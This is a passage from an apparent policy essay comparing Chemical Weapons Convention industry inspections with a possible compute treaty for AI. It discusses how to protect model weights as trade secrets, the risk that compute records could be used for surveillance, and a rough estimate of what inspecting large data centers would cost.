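Chemical companies, like AI companies, worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. A visitor who understands a chemical process can work out the recipe by looking at the pipes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect confidential information unrelated to compliance, and 77% of the pages that governments submitted to the OPCW in 2018 were classified. Consultation also helped, and the UK government told companies in its inspection guidance that the convention had entered into force in Britain after intensive discussions with the chemical industry.

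A model is easier to steal than a chemical process because a competitor who copies the weights has the finished product and doesn't need to build a plant. A UN advisory board therefore looks for ways to verify claims without undermining confidentiality or competition, in a brief summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. The simplest protection is to keep weights and code on the company's premises and let inspectors take away only a result, such as whether a job stayed under the limit. Privacy-preserving proofs may eventually make inspection visits unnecessary. Some risk would remain, and companies are right to insist that inspectors face prosecution in their own countries if they leak confidential information.

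The surveillance objection is harder to answer. A list of who trains what, with names, bills and dates, could help a government find dissidents' software or help a favoured company. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to use confidential information they receive from the OPCW only for the convention's purposes, but it has no similar rule for what a government learns from its own companies. A compute treaty could add one, barring the tax office, the police and the industry ministry from using the files without a separate legal basis. It could also leave small customers' names with the provider unless an inspector asked for them. Neither rule would restrain a government that ignores its own laws, but such a government can probably already seize the provider's records.

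The OPCW's figures allow a rough estimate of what inspections would cost. Its 200 industry inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. At that rate, visiting 500 large data centers four times a year would take about 22,000 inspector-days, ten times the OPCW's figure. That would require roughly 110 inspectors, each spending 200 days a year on site. Assuming each inspector costs $300,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the total would be $33 million a year. By comparison, the 100,000 chips on State A's campus would have cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices.

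Meters, stored records and staff to check customers would cost operators more than inspectors would, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The total would also rise steeply if inspectors had to visit every cluster of 16 chips, since a large country could have thousands of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors keep costs down by visiting most plants very rarely. This is tolerable because turning a pesticide factory into a weapons plant takes time and leaves equipment to find. A cloud tenant can switch from serving a model to training one in minutes, so members of a compute treaty would have to spend more on inspecting each large site and accept knowing much less about the small ones.
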